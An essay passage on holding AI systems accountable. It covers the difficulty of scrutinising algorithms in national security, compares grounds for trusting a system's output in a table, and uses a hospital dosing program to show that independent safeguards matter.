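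Scrutiny matters even more where lawsuits are rarely possible. Lawfare's review of a book by Ashley Deeks on AI in national security describes how government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, and so to judge whether an operation is legal. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI tools shift power from agency lawyers to engineers. People harmed by a secret operation may never learn that an algorithm was involved, so they cannot claim damages, however generous the law is. Officials who can examine the system may be the only people able to hold anyone to account. O'Keefe and Winter are therefore right that accountability suffers when systems become harder to scrutinise, but how much it suffers depends on what the law requires people to prove.

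### How the grounds compare

| Ground | What it supports | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checked result | This answer, whatever produced it | The check leaves out something the user needs |
| Expert's opinion | Answers that have no formal check | The expert is wrong or biased, or repeats the system's own view |
| User's judgment | The decision to use the system here and now | Fatigue and habit weaken it |
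| Institution | The conduct of those who make and run the system | It lacks access, power or independence, or acts too late |

A hospital that uses a program to recommend drug doses could combine all four. Simple software could compare each dose with the maximum for the patient's weight, which would catch a dose ten times too high. A pharmacist might notice that a dose below the maximum is still wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. The ward sister might stop using the program on a night when half the staff are new. A regulator could use incident reports to look for rarer harms.

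This works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the company that made the program also supplied the table of maximum doses, the pharmacist looked up difficult cases in the same program, and the regulator relied on the company's reports, one mistake by the company could get past all three safeguards.
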